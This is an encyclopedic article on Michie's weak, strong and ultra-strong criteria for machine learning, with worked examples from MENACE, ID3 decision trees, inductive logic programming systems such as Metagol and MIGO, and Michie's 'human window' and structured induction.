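# Weak and strong machine learning: Michie's requirement that a learner state what it has learned in symbols

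## What separates a weak learner from a strong one?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies programs that get better at a task as they process examples. In 1988 the British computer scientist Donald Michie proposed three grades of such programs. A weak learner improves its performance with data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols that a person can read. With an ultra-strong learner, people who study its output also get better at the task.

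A learning program starts from training data, which are examples that usually come with the right answer, such as e-mails marked as spam or not spam. From these it produces a model, which takes in a new case and returns an output. In many models the learned part consists of weights, numbers that set how much each feature of the input counts towards the output, while in others it is a list of rules. An older and more general word for what the program learns is "hypothesis", a candidate account of how inputs relate to outputs that the program chooses because it fits the examples. Researchers test the model on unseen cases, since a program that only stored its training data would answer every stored example correctly and might fail on everything else. A model's predictive accuracy is the share of unseen cases it gets right.

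### Michie's three criteria

Michie worked at Bletchley Park during the Second World War and then had a career in biology. The publisher's note to Michie's *On Machine Intelligence* (1986) records that he formed the Experimental Programming Unit at Edinburgh in 1965, directed a robot project called FREDDY and held the university's chair of Machine Intelligence until 1985. By 1988 he was chief scientist of the Turing Institute in Glasgow. He set out his criteria that year in "Machine learning in the next five years", a paper for the European Working Session on Learning. Three decades later Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, restated them. In their paraphrase:

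- The weak criterion covers a learner that predicts better as the amount of data grows.
- The strong criterion adds that the learner must provide its hypotheses in symbolic form.
- The ultra-strong criterion adds that the learner must teach the hypothesis to a person, whose performance then rises above the level that the person would reach by studying the training data alone.

Symbolic form here means rules, formulas, programs or sentences whose parts have stated meanings, so that a reader can examine them one at a time. Each criterion includes the one before it, so a program that prints clear rules but predicts no better with more data does not count as a learner under any of them.

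Muggleton and colleagues describe Michie's scheme as having two orthogonal axes, predictive accuracy and comprehensibility, so a weak learner can be more accurate than a strong one. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes two systems that can serve as examples. Meta-DENDRAL, part of a Stanford project of the 1960s and 1970s, learned rules for interpreting mass spectra, the measurements from which chemists infer the structure of a molecule. AlphaFold 2 is a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins, and its public database covers more than 200 million of them. AlphaFold 2 stores what it has learned in its weights, so it is a weak learner on Michie's scale, though this does not make it the less capable program. Meta-DENDRAL is the better candidate for the strong grade because it learned explicit rules.

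Testing the ultra-strong criterion requires comparing two groups of people, because people may improve by studying the training data without help. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats the criterion as a measurable gain in human performance after people receive the learned theory.

In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) used a database that gave the outcome of every position in the chess endgame of king and queen against king and two bishops. They sent thirteen chess masters and analysts a perfect 71-move win from the database and asked them to describe the phases of play. Three replied. One found no special phases, and another could see no pattern by which a player might find the manoeuvres in the right order. Although the database was complete, even experts could draw little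 from it that they could teach. One stated aim of Michie's project was to develop machine methods for teaching concepts to human experts in such domains.

In *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills*, Michie (1995) accepted black boxes, components whose inner workings nobody can follow, at the lowest levels of a machine-built theory, but rejected them above a certain level. He added that a symbolic method alone does not make a theory transparent, and that for non-trivial problems the theory usually needs some structure as well.

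### Two weak learners and a rule

Michie's best-known learning machine, MENACE (the Machine Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine), meets only the weak criterion. It played noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) describes the original machine, made of matchboxes and coloured beads, and a later simulation of it on a Pegasus 2 computer. Each matchbox stood for a position in which the machine had to move, and each colour of bead stood for a square. The operator found the box for the current position, drew a bead at random and played the square of that colour. After the game, the operator adjusted every box used, adding three extra beads of the drawn colour for a win or one for a draw, and leaving the drawn bead out after a loss.

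Chalkdust's *Menace*, an article in a mathematics magazine, gives the starting bead counts. Michie put four beads for each possible move into the box for the machine's first turn, three into the boxes for its second turn, two for the third and one for the fourth. An empty board has only three different openings, the centre, a corner and the middle of a side, because the rest are rotations or reflections of these. The first box therefore held twelve beads, and each opening had a one in three chance. If MENACE opens in a corner and wins, the box then holds seven corner beads out of fifteen, and the chance of a corner opening rises from 33 to 47 per cent. After a loss, it would instead hold three out of eleven, and the chance would fall to 27 per cent.

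The machine learned only through this adjustment of its bead counts. In its first tournament against Michie, which lasted 220 games over 16 hours, it drew consistently after about 20 games. Michie then tried more unusual lines of play and won for a while, until the bead counts shifted again.

MENACE is partly transparent, though, because anyone can open a box and count the beads. Michie (1982) later described the idea of his first paper as dividing the problem into a mosaic of small pieces, and remarked that the principle had since become known as "rule-based" learning. Each box amounts to a very small rule: in this position, prefer these squares, with these odds. But MENACE has no statement that covers more than one box. A human player has such statements, for example "if the opponent has two in a line and the third square is empty, play there." MENACE stores the same advice as separate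 bead counts in many boxes. A person could compare the boxes and work out the general rule, but then the person, not the machine, would have formulated it.

Neural networks learn by similar small adjustments, with decimals in place of beads. A simple component of such a network, the logistic unit, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and converts the total *z* into a number between 0 and 1 by the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Take a unit with two inputs, weights of 0.5 and −0.2 and a bias of 0. The training example has the value 1 for both inputs, and its label, the right answer, is also 1. One step of gradient descent, the standard method of shifting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, goes as follows:

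1. The total is 0.5 × 1 + (−0.2) × 1 + 0 = 0.3.
2. The output is 1/(1 + e^(−0.3)), or about 0.574.
3. The error, label minus output, is 1 − 0.574 = 0.426.
4. Each weight changes by the learning rate times the error times its input. With a rate of 0.1 this is 0.1 × 0.426 × 1, or about 0.043. The bias changes by the same amount.
5. The new weights are 0.543 and −0.157, and the new bias is 0.043.

On the same example the unit now returns about 0.605, which is closer to 1. Both weights rose by the same amount because both inputs were 1, so the step does not distinguish an input that mattered from one that happened to be present.

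With two named inputs, a statistician could still interpret the result. A weight of 0.543 means that the presence of the first feature multiplies the odds of a positive answer by about 1.7. Most weights in a large network can't be read this way because they apply to the outputs of other units, which have no names. A single training step may change billions of weights, and an engineer can record the changes exactly, but only as a list of decimals.

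In Michie's chess experiments, the task was to recognise illegal positions with a white king, a white rook and a black king on the board and White to move. Each row of training data gave a pair of co-ordinates for each piece, followed by the answer. For example, the row "4 8 3 2 4 7 yes" puts the white king directly above the black king and marks the position as illegal. Michie put one line of the theory that a learner should find into English, roughly as follows: if the two kings are vertically, horizontally or diagonally adjacent, the position is illegal. A chess player can check this rule against the laws of the game without running a program, apply it to positions that are not in the data, or correct it without changing the other rules.

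### Describing a hypothesis and describing an update

Muggleton and colleagues speak of "hypotheses" in symbolic form. A hypothesis is the account that the system holds at a given moment, especially when learning is over. One could also ask the learner to express each update, meaning the change that learning makes inside the system, such as a new set of weights or a new rule.

A program from Michie's project did express its updates in symbols, in the same year as his three criteria. Michie and Hayes-Michie print part of a session with CIGOL, Stephen Muggleton's program for inductive logic programming, the learning of logic programs from examples. The user typed in two illegal chess positions, both with the rook on h1. The white king and black king stood on c4 and d5 in the first position, and on c5 and d6 in the second. CIGOL asked the user to approve the generalisation that a position is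 always illegal when the rook is on h1, the white king is anywhere on the c-file and the black king is anywhere on the d-file. The user typed "n" for no, and the program stored the generalisation as false. CIGOL then proposed a narrower rule that used a new relation, p39, which held between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6. It asked for a better name, and the user typed "adjacent". Each change appeared as a few lines of text that the user could reject or name before it became part of the program.

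Someone who reads a learner's final hypothesis can test whether it is correct, but cannot tell from it which examples led to which clause, or whether a later version lost something an earlier one had right. Someone who reads the updates can stop a bad one, and can reconstruct the final hypothesis from the starting point and all the updates.

A learner may express what it has learned in symbols without showing what changed when it was given new examples. ID3, a program by Ross Quinlan, builds a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in an answer. Michie and Hayes-Michie, who credit ID3 as the basis of the commercial systems of their day, point out that such a tree is logically equivalent to a conditional expression in a programming language, and therefore symbolic. But ID3 builds its tree from a complete training set. If a user adds examples and runs it again, it builds another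 whole tree, and the user has to find the differences.

A description of an update is only as readable as the part of the system that changed. "The second weight rose by 0.043" is exact and explicit, but it tells readers nothing about the task unless they already know what the second weight does. A learner that must state its updates in symbols therefore also needs parts with stated meanings.

### How the second axis disappeared

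Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997) gave the field a definition of learning that leaves out Michie's second axis. A program learns if its performance on some class of tasks T, as scored by a measure P, improves with experience E. For MENACE, the task is noughts and crosses, the measure might be the share of games it does not lose, and the experience is the games it has played. This is essentially the weak criterion in general form, because it does not depend on how the program stores what it has learned.

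Riddle (1998), in lecture notes that use the definition, observes that it is broad enough to include rote learning, and even a database that gives better answers because its users have corrected the entries. Whether a program counts as having learned also depends heavily on the choice of P. Arthur Samuel's draughts program, an early success of the field, became worse at beating strong opponents after it had learned from games against weak ones. If P is the score against strong players, the program does not count as having learned from those games, even though it had certainly learned something from them.

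Muggleton and colleagues argue that definitions of this type ultimately favoured statistical methods over symbolic ones because predictive accuracy was easy to measure and comprehensibility was not, so the definitions of the 1990s kept only accuracy. If two programs are compared on test accuracy alone, readable rules give one no advantage, and a rival that combines thousands of weights ranks higher even if it is only half a percentage point more accurate.

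Mitchell's definition leaves room for comprehensibility, since P can be any measure, and Riddle lists human comprehension as one possibility. The difficulty was practical, as others noticed at the time. *Machine Learning: Between Accuracy and Interpretability* (Bratko, 1997) calls accuracy the usual measure of success, asks for a criterion of interpretability beside it, and describes formalising one as a completely new task. Muggleton and colleagues report that they knew of no earlier documented attempt to apply the ultra-strong criterion to any system, and they blame the lack of a working definition of human comprehension. This supports their account of why comprehensibility fell out of use as a second axis. It is weaker support for the claim, made by researchers who build symbolic learners, that Mitchell's definition tilted the field towards statistics. Statistical methods might have gained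 much of their influence through their accuracy under either definition.

### Other meanings of "weak" and "strong"

"Weak" and "strong" have a different meaning in boosting, a technique that combines many simple models into one accurate model. There, both words refer to accuracy, and a weak learner is a method that with high probability produces a classifier better than chance. *A computationally and cognitively plausible model of supervised and unsupervised learning* (2020) describes how AdaBoost, a boosting algorithm, trains the same weak learner repeatedly on different weightings of the training data and combines the results into a strong learner. This usage can conflict with Michie's. A common weak learner is the decision stump, a rule that tests a single condition, such as whether a patient's temperature exceeds 38 degrees. A stump is about as readable as a model can be, while a weighted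 vote of several hundred stumps is strong in the boosting sense but much harder to read.

In philosophy, "strong AI" is the claim that suitably programmed computers can manipulate symbols that the computers themselves understand. Sloman (1985) defends this claim in *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* Michie's strong criterion instead concerns what people can read in a machine's output. ID3 can meet it by printing a decision tree, whether or not anything in the computer understands the questions in the tree.

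## How does a symbolic learner state what it has learned?

A symbolic learner builds its model from parts that already have a meaning, so it can state what it has learned by printing the model. Quinlan's ID3 arranges named attributes into a decision tree. Inductive logic programming (ILP) combines named relations into rules, and some ILP systems can also define relations that are not in their input.

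### Choosing the questions in a decision tree

Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, traces ID3 to a problem Michie set him. In the endgame of king and rook against king and knight, the program had to decide from features of the position alone whether the side with the knight would lose within a fixed number of moves.

Each training case for ID3 is a list of attribute values together with the case's class. The program chooses one attribute, divides the cases by their values for it, and repeats this on each group until every group contains only one class. Usually many decision trees fit the same cases. Quinlan prefers a simple one because it is more likely to reflect some structure in the problem, and so to classify unseen cases correctly. There are too many trees to try them all, so ID3 picks at each point the attribute that most reduces the uncertainty about the class. It may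 therefore miss a better tree.

The measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a group with *p* positive and *n* negative cases it is

I(p, n) = −(p/(p+n)) log₂(p/(p+n)) − (n/(p+n)) log₂(n/(p+n)).

Entropy is 0 when all the cases belong to one class and 1 bit when the two classes are equally common. The information gain of an attribute is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy of the groups after it, with each group weighted by its size.

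Suppose that four of eight e-mails are spam. Five of the eight contain a link, and four of those five are spam. The three without a link are all legitimate. The gain from asking about links is then as follows:

1. Before the split there are 4 positive and 4 negative cases, so the entropy is 1 bit.
2. The group with links has 4 positive cases and 1 negative, and its entropy is 0.722 bits.
3. The group without links has 3 negative cases, and its entropy is 0.
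4. The weighted average is 5/8 × 0.722 + 3/8 × 0 = 0.451 bits.
5. The gain is 1 − 0.451 = 0.549 bits.

Suppose also that six of the e-mails, including all four spam messages, come from unknown senders. Asking about the sender would gain only 0.311 bits, so ID3 asks about links first. If the one legitimate e-mail with a link comes from a known sender, a second question about the sender completes the tree. Each path from the top of the tree to an answer is a rule:

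- If the e-mail contains a link and the sender is unknown, it is spam.
- If the e-mail contains a link and the sender is known, it is legitimate.
- If the e-mail contains no link, it is legitimate.

Quinlan's example has fourteen Saturday mornings, nine of them suitable for some unspecified activity. Testing the outlook gains 0.246 bits of information, humidity 0.151, wind 0.048 and temperature 0.029. In the finished tree, a morning is suitable if it is overcast, if it is sunny with normal humidity, or if it is rainy without wind. Temperature does not appear in the tree, so a reader can see that it was not needed to classify these fourteen cases.

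### Learning relations

ID3's attributes describe each case as a whole, which makes some simple ideas hard to express. For example, Michie's chess rule about adjacent kings concerns a relation between two pieces. ID3 could use that relation directly only if someone had supplied "the kings are adjacent" as an attribute. Otherwise it would have to express the relation through many tests on co-ordinates.

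ILP works with relations from the start. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive logic programming at 30*, define a learning task by three sets: background knowledge B, positive examples E⁺ and negative examples E⁻. In the strict version of the task, the learner must find a hypothesis H, a set of logical rules, such that

- H ∪ B ⊨ e for every e in E⁺, and
- H ∪ B ⊭ e for every e in E⁻.

The symbol ⊨ means "entails". Every positive example must follow logically from the hypothesis and the background knowledge together, and no negative example may follow from them.

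Metagol is an ILP system whose basic version takes up less than 100 lines of the programming language Prolog. Its method, meta-interpretive learning, consists in trying to prove the positive examples and keeping a record of the rules that the proofs would need. The user supplies templates, known in the field as metarules, which are rules with blanks where the names of relations would go. The "chain" template is

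P(x, y) if Q(x, z) and R(z, y).

Here x, y and z stand for individuals, and P, Q and R are the blanks. *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (2021) gives a simple example. If the background knowledge already contains the relation "parent", the learner can put "grandparent" for P and "parent" for both Q and R. This gives a correct one-line definition: x is a grandparent of y if x is a parent of some z and z is a parent of y.

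Cropper and Dumančić make the task harder by supplying only "mother" and "father". One positive example is that Ann is a grandparent of Amelia. Metagol proceeds as follows:

1. It looks for a fact or an existing rule that proves grandparent(ann, amelia), and finds none.
2. It tries a simpler template, P(x, y) if Q(x, y). This needs a known relation that holds directly between Ann and Amelia. There is none, so Metagol abandons the template.
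3. It tries the chain template with "grandparent" for P. It now needs a person z such that Q(ann, z) and R(z, amelia) both hold.
4. The fact mother(ann, amy) fills Q with "mother" and identifies z as Amy.
5. The fact mother(amy, amelia) fills R with "mother", which completes the proof.
6. Metagol keeps the names of the relations and drops the individuals. The result is the clause grandparent(x, y) if mother(x, z) and mother(z, y).

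This clause covers only a mother's mother. A second example, in which Steve is a grandparent of Amelia through his daughter Amy, leads by the same steps to a clause with "father" in place of the first "mother". After proving all the positive examples, Metagol checks the negative ones, such as the statement that Amy is a grandparent of Amelia. If the program entails any of them, Metagol goes back and looks for different proofs.

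### Inventing a missing relation

Continuing in this way would produce four clauses, one for each combination of mother and father. Metagol in fact returns a shorter program:

```
grandparent(x,y)    if  grandparent_1(x,z) and grandparent_1(z,y)
grandparent_1(x,y)  if  father(x,y)
grandparent_1(x,y)  if  mother(x,y)
```

In *Learning higher-order logic programs*, Cropper, Morel and Muggleton (2019) define an invention as a relation name that occurs in the hypothesis but not in the background knowledge or the examples. For example, the invented relation grandparent_1 is what English speakers call "parent".

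Metagol invents new relations because of how it limits the size of its programs. It first searches for a solution with one clause, then two, and so on. When it allows *d* clauses, it also provides *d* − 1 unused names that can fill the blanks in the templates. If Metagol puts one of these names into a blank, it must also prove the new relation, so it applies the templates again to find a definition. In the family example, three clauses are enough once "parent" exists, so Metagol finds this program before it tries any with four.

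Some tasks cannot be solved without inventing a relation. Cropper and Dumančić ask Metagol to learn a program that returns "p" from the list i, l, p. The only template is the chain, and the only relations are "head", the first item of a list, and "tail", everything after the first item. Reaching the third item takes three steps, but one use of the chain allows only two. Metagol therefore invents a relation, f_1, that takes the tail twice, and the program then takes the head of what remains. Inventions can also reduce repetition. In an example from *Turning 30* (2020), a program that drops the first four items of a list uses one invented relation twice.

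Metagol makes up relation names by adding a number to the task's name, as in grandparent_1. Muggleton and colleagues call a relation name "private" if readers do not already know it. Finding out whether readers can work out its meaning takes an experiment.

### A strategy for noughts and crosses

MENACE, Michie's noughts-and-crosses machine, never produced a rule that covered more than one matchbox. In *Machine Discovery of Comprehensible Strategies for Simple Games Using Meta-interpretive Learning*, Muggleton and Hocquette (2019) used Metagol to build MIGO, a program that learns such rules for the same game. They gave it two templates and three relations, which define legal moves from one position to another, won positions and drawn positions. One template adds a condition on the position that a move produces, and the other adds the condition that no further move of a certain type is available.

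MIGO practised against an opponent that played perfectly. A player cannot recover from a bad move against such an opponent, so if MIGO won, every move it had made must have been good, and it could use them all as positive examples of winning moves. When MENACE won, by contrast, it was also rewarded for any mistakes that its opponent had failed to exploit. Since a perfect opponent never loses from an empty board, Muggleton and Hocquette started each game after one move by each side.

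Ai and colleagues print the winning rules that MIGO learned. With one redundant condition removed and "if" and "and" in place of the Prolog symbols, they are:

```
win_1(A,B)      if  move(A,B) and won(B)
win_2_1_1(A,B)  if  move(A,B) and not win_1(B,C)
win_2(A,B)      if  win_2_1_1(A,B) and not win_2_1_1(B,C)
win_3_1_1(A,B)  if  win_2_1_1(A,B) and not win_2(B,C)
win_3(A,B)      if  win_3_1_1(A,B) and not win_3_1_1(B,C)
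```

A and B are the positions before and after a move, and a condition of the form "not ... (B,C)" means that the other player has no such move from B. In English the rules read:

- **win_1:** A move wins at once if it is legal and leads to a won position.
- **win_2_1_1:** A move is safe for one turn if it is legal and the opponent cannot win with the next move.
- **win_2:** A move wins in two if it is safe for one turn and the opponent has no reply that is safe for one turn.
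- **win_3_1_1:** A move is safe for two turns if it is safe for one turn and the opponent has no move that wins in two.
- **win_3:** A move wins in three if it is safe for two turns and the opponent has no reply that is safe for two turns.

The phrases "safe for one turn" and "safe for two turns" translate two relations that MIGO invented. The rule for win_2 describes what players call a double threat, in which the player can complete a line on the next turn whatever the opponent does. MIGO built the rule by using one invented relation twice, once for each player.

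None of these rules refers to squares or lines, so they can apply to other two-player games. Muggleton and Hocquette transferred strategies between Hexapawn, a small game with pawns, and noughts and crosses, and found that MIGO learned the second game faster with the transferred strategies than without them. They also compared MIGO with MENACE and two forms of Q-learning, a method that estimates a value for each move in each position, by measuring how far each program's results fell short of perfect play from the same starting positions. MIGO had the smallest total shortfall.

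MIGO had some advantages in this comparison because it started with a definition of a won position and templates that suit games of this type. It was also slow, with its better version taking about 0.15 seconds of computing time per round of noughts and crosses, a hundred times as long as MENACE. Muggleton and Hocquette add that MIGO may learn rules that are too general without negative examples, and that it can't be used for larger games because it needs a perfect opponent. A later variant, MIPlain, also learns from bad moves.

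### How a new example changes the program

A logic program that fails to cover a new positive example needs another clause or a broader version of an existing one, and a program that covers a new negative example has a clause that is too broad.

One of Cropper and Dumančić's small data sets has two birds, Betty, who can swim, and Alice, who can fly. Suppose that the learner knows at first only that Betty is a penguin. The shortest rule that fits is

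penguin(x) if bird(x).

Alice then arrives as a counterexample, because she is a bird but not a penguin. One further condition repairs the rule:

penguin(x) if bird(x) and not can(x, fly).

A reader can see what changed and which example caused it. A reader who knows about ostriches can also object that the new rule is still too broad, even though the data contains no ostriches.

Many symbolic learners, however, do not make such small repairs. Metagol looks for the smallest program that fits all the examples. For the first two grandparents it needs two clauses, one for a mother's mother and one for a mother's father. For all four it returns the three clauses built around "parent" and keeps neither of the earlier ones. The new program still covers the old cases, but a reader has to work this out because every line has changed. MIGO likewise relearns its whole strategy after each game.

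According to Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, ID3 collects cases that refute its current tree, adds them to its set of examples, and builds a new tree from scratch. It does this up to 19 or 20 times on a hard problem. Michie says this shocks many people, who tend to hold on to a theory and patch it.

A single new case can rearrange a tree. Suppose a ninth e-mail arrives, a spam message from an unknown sender with no link. The gain from asking about links falls from 0.549 to 0.229 bits, while the gain from asking about the sender rises slightly to 0.320. The question about the sender moves to the top of the tree, so every rule must now start with it. Both trees are easy to read, but the change between them is harder to follow than the change in the penguin rule.

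### Vocabulary

No rearrangement of the tree can separate the ninth e-mail from two of the legitimate ones, which also come from unknown senders and contain no link. Quinlan calls such attributes "inadequate", because no tree that uses only them can classify every case correctly. Someone has to supply another attribute, such as whether the message asks for money.

Michie knew of no source for these attributes except a specialist in the subject. In his account, specialists are much better at naming the relevant measurements than at stating the rules by which they decide. He cites a study of soybean diseases in which a program learned rules from 307 diagnosed plants, each described by 35 features. Its rules were right for more than 99 per cent of 376 new plants. A plant pathologist's rules were right for 83 per cent, and for 93 per cent after he worked to improve them.

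Finding the attributes can also take much longer than the learning. Quinlan later extended Michie's chess problem by one move, which made it considerably harder, and worked out 49 attributes to describe a position. ID3 then built a tree from 715 positions in 34 seconds.

An ILP system depends on its background knowledge in the same way. Cropper and Dumančić describe a drug-design project in which the program Golem learned rules that predict when one drug is more active than another. The rules refer to properties such as the flexibility and polarisability of the chemical group at a certain position in the molecule. A chemist can read the rules because chemists had put those properties into the background knowledge. Predicate invention extends the vocabulary only by combining existing terms, so Metagol could build "parent" from "mother" and "father" but could not have invented "polarisability"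 from family relations.

Users of Metagol must also choose the templates. Too few may exclude the correct program, and with too many the search may never finish. Cropper and Dumančić consider Metagol unsuitable for users who know little about the form the solution will take.

### Noise

Training data often contain errors, and a learner that must fit every example cannot ignore them. If a clerk records Amy as Amelia's grandparent when Amy is her mother, Metagol must find a program that makes the false record true or return nothing. Cropper and Dumančić list the inability to handle noisy examples among Metagol's main limitations.

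Newer systems allow some errors but penalise them. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues, 2025) describes an established method that minimises the number of conditions and conclusions in the program plus the number of training examples it gets wrong. The one-line definition of "grandparent" in terms of "parent" has three such parts, so if it misclassifies one example, its score is 4. Adding a three-part clause to accommodate that example would raise the score to 6, so the learner keeps the simple definition and treats the example as noise. If five examples needed the same extra clause, the simple definition would score 8, and the learner would add the clause.

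Sharma and colleagues replace this count with the length in bits of a message that states the hypothesis and then the examples, assuming the hypothesis is true. In their illustration, the possible examples are the digits from 0 to 9. The digits 2 and 5 belong to the concept and 3 does not, and the hypothesis is that the concept covers the prime numbers. Stating the hypothesis takes 12.1 bits and stating the examples takes 5.4, for a total of 17.5. Two of those bits specify which three of the four primes occur as examples. Under the hypothesis that every digit belongs, specifying the three examples would take 6.9 bits, because there are 120 ways to choose three digits out of ten. The measure therefore penalises rules that cover too much, even when no negative examples refute them.

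In experiments by Sharma and colleagues, the new measure led to more accurate programs than the old one when examples were few or one class was much more common than the other. The two measures did about equally well on noisy data.

### The size of the search

The number of possible programs grows very fast. Cropper and colleagues give an upper bound for learners that use templates. Let there be *m* templates, each with at most *j* conditions, and let *p* be the number of relation names. A template has at most *j* + 1 blanks, one in the conclusion and one in each condition, and any of the *p* names can go into each. One template therefore yields at most p^(j+1) clauses, and all the templates together yield at most m·p^(j+1). A program of *n* clauses involves *n* such choices, so the number of programs is at most

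(m·p^(j+1))^n = m^n · p^((1+j)n).

The family example has two templates, three relation names ("mother", "father" and "grandparent") and at most two conditions in a clause. This gives 2 × 3³ = 54 possible programs with one clause, and 54³ = 157,464 with three. For programs of three clauses, Metagol also invents two new names, which raises *p* to 5 and the bound to 15,625,000. The facts in the background knowledge rule out most choices during the proof, so Metagol does not test all of these programs, but the growth explains why it struggles to learn large ones.

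One remedy is to shrink the hypothesis space before the search starts. *Logical reduction of metarules* (2019) proposes removing redundant templates. This should also improve accuracy, since a learner should make fewer errors when it searches a smaller space, as long as that space still contains the correct program. *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025) uses logical reasoning to remove useless rules before the search.

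Another remedy is to learn from failed attempts. Popper, a more recent ILP system than Metagol, generates a hypothesis, tests it on the examples and turns each failure into a constraint on later hypotheses. *Symmetry breaking for inductive logic programming* (2025) explains one such constraint. If a rule covers no positive example, adding conditions to it cannot help, because a stricter rule cannot cover an example that the original missed. Popper can therefore discard the stricter versions without testing them. The paper's own contribution, symmetry breaking, is meant to stop the system from considering the same rule again in an equivalent form.

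More examples do not remove the problem. *Inductive First-Order Formula Synthesis by ASP* (2026) points out that the computation needed to check examples grows roughly in proportion to their number, while each further example excludes fewer of the remaining hypotheses. It finds that methods that generalise from specific cases scale worse to large sets of examples than methods that start from general rules and narrow them.

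These improvements have made ILP usable on larger problems. *HyDI* (2026) combines Popper with deep learning to classify entries in ChEBI, a large catalogue of chemical compounds. The paper cites Popper's tolerance of noise and its performance on large domains as the reasons for choosing it. A language model can also propose the rules. In the tests in *ALBI* (2026), a language model needed fewer than two rounds of proposals on average, but Popper was 3 to 20 times faster and could guarantee a complete search.

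## Is a model in symbolic form one that people can read?

A symbolic learner can print its model, but the printout may be too long or too strange for anyone to use. Michie's strong criterion sets no limit on length. A decision tree that asks twelve yes-or-no questions about each case can contain up to 4,095 questions in total and 4,096 endpoints. A person could trace one case through it in a few minutes and list the twelve answers that led to the result, but would still know nothing about the other 4,095 paths. Such a tree meets the strong criterion, but its readers may learn nothing about the subject from it.

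Michie's colleagues met this problem in chess. If ID3's examples include every legal position of an endgame, the finished tree is certain to classify all of them correctly. The trees were also efficient. In 1982 Michie compared three programs for one difficult chess classification. A search through possible moves took 7.67 milliseconds and 2,100 words of computer memory, a look-up table took 1.12 milliseconds and 67,700 words, and ID3's tree took 0.96 milliseconds and 2,500 words. Quinlan's best hand-written program was about 30 per cent less efficient than the tree, and on a more complex problem the difference rose to 400 per cent.

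None of this made the trees readable. Shapiro, then a doctoral student at Edinburgh who had help from Michie, wrote in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (1983) that earlier computer induction had produced "machine-oriented rules opaque to the user". This was his judgement as a programmer, since there was not yet an agreed way to measure how well people understand a rule.

### The human window

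In *Human Window on the World*, Michie (1985) recalls a chess program that Kenneth Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories presented at a Toronto conference in 1977. The program played the endgame of king and queen against king and rook. Thompson had no complete set of rules for this endgame, so his computer worked backwards through all four million positions and stored the best move for each in a table.

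The side with the queen can win from almost every position, and chess masters can normally do so against a human opponent. Van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* quotes an earlier account by Michie of games played in Toronto. Two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, played the queen's side against Thompson's table and could not win despite many attempts. They then wanted to know the main ideas behind the defence, but Thompson had none to offer. The table contained a move for every position but no concepts such as driving a king to the edge of the board.

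Michie used the term "human window" for the range of representations that people can both understand and carry out mentally. Van Emden and Vellino explain it by comparing two extreme ways to program an endgame:

- A search program contains little more than the rules of chess and an instruction to try every line of play. People can easily check that it is correct. They cannot carry it out, because human short-term memory fails after a few layers of moves and replies.
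- A look-up table could be printed like a telephone directory, and anyone could find the right move in it. But the move comes without a reason and may even look wrong to a chess master.

Many programs lie between these extremes and replace some calculation with memory. A program could group the positions that call for the same move and describe each group by a rule. It could also divide the endgame into stages, each with its own goal, and search only as far as the next goal. People can understand programs from the search end of the range up to some point, and can carry out programs from the table end up to some point. The human window is the overlap, where people can both understand a program and carry it out. Michie wanted researchers to find out whether a given task has such an overlap and, if so, to write the program inside it.

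Van Emden and Vellino argue that the programs in the middle are also the cheapest when both processor time and memory cost money, because near either extreme, using a little more of one saves a great deal of the other. But a program can be economical without being readable. ID3's tree had the lowest product of time and memory in Michie's comparison, and Shapiro expected ordinary induction on a hard endgame to produce complete rules that nobody could follow.

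For some tasks, people may be able to understand only part of the problem. The endgame scholar A. J. Roycroft studied the chess endgame of king and two bishops against king and knight. Michie and Hayes-Michie report that he achieved at least partial mastery but could not master all of it. They then turned to the endgame of queen against two bishops, which they considered even harder for people to grasp.

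### Structured induction

Shapiro set himself a standard close to the human window. He called a set of rules "brain-compatible" if a person can understand it and check it by applying it mentally to any example. He said that some programs of his day failed the first condition and almost all failed the second.

His method, which he developed with Tim Niblett, was structured induction. It divides a problem into named subproblems and learns a small tree for each:

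1. A chess expert lists the attributes that matter most to the problem.
2. The expert and a programmer decide which attributes they can code directly. Each of the others becomes a subproblem, which the expert divides in the same way.
3. Starting with the lowest subproblems, ID3 builds a tree for each one from examples that the expert supplies.
4. The expert tries the tree on new positions. If it gets one wrong, the expert adds that position to the examples or corrects a faulty attribute, and ID3 builds the tree again.
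5. The expert gives the finished tree a meaningful name, and the tree then serves as a single attribute at the next level up.

Shapiro allowed no more than seven attributes in a tree and tried to keep the code for each attribute to one screen. When the code for one attribute reached 55 lines, he turned it into a subproblem.

He first applied the method to king and pawn against king, which has 83,622 legal positions with Black to move, excluding mirror images. The top-level tree contains six questions, and Black loses if the answer to any of them is yes. The first is whether the pawn can run to the end of the board unaided. The second is whether White can reach a certain favourable arrangement of the pieces. The next three cover pawns on the edge of the board, on the fifth or sixth rank, and on the seventh rank. The last is whether Black can stop either of two White plans but not both. If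 every answer is no, the game is a draw.

For comparison, Shapiro had ID3 build 128 single trees, using 32 attributes from all the subproblems at once. All 128 classified every position correctly, as the structured version did. The structured version took 19.1 milliseconds per position, against an average of 23.9 for the single trees, although 36 of the single trees were faster. Dividing the problem into subproblems therefore did not reduce accuracy and slowed classification little, if at all. It also gave the trees a simpler shape. In each structured tree, one answer to a question gives the tree's result and the other leads to the next question, so a person can read the tree from top to bottom like a checklist.

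Shapiro also noticed how much rare exceptions added to a tree's size. The tree for one subproblem needed 17 nodes, each either a question about the position or an answer. Without two attributes that dealt with special cases, the tree shrank to 13 nodes and was still right for 99.998 per cent of positions. He suggested that for harder problems it might be better to handle such exceptions separately, so that the main rule stayed within the human window.

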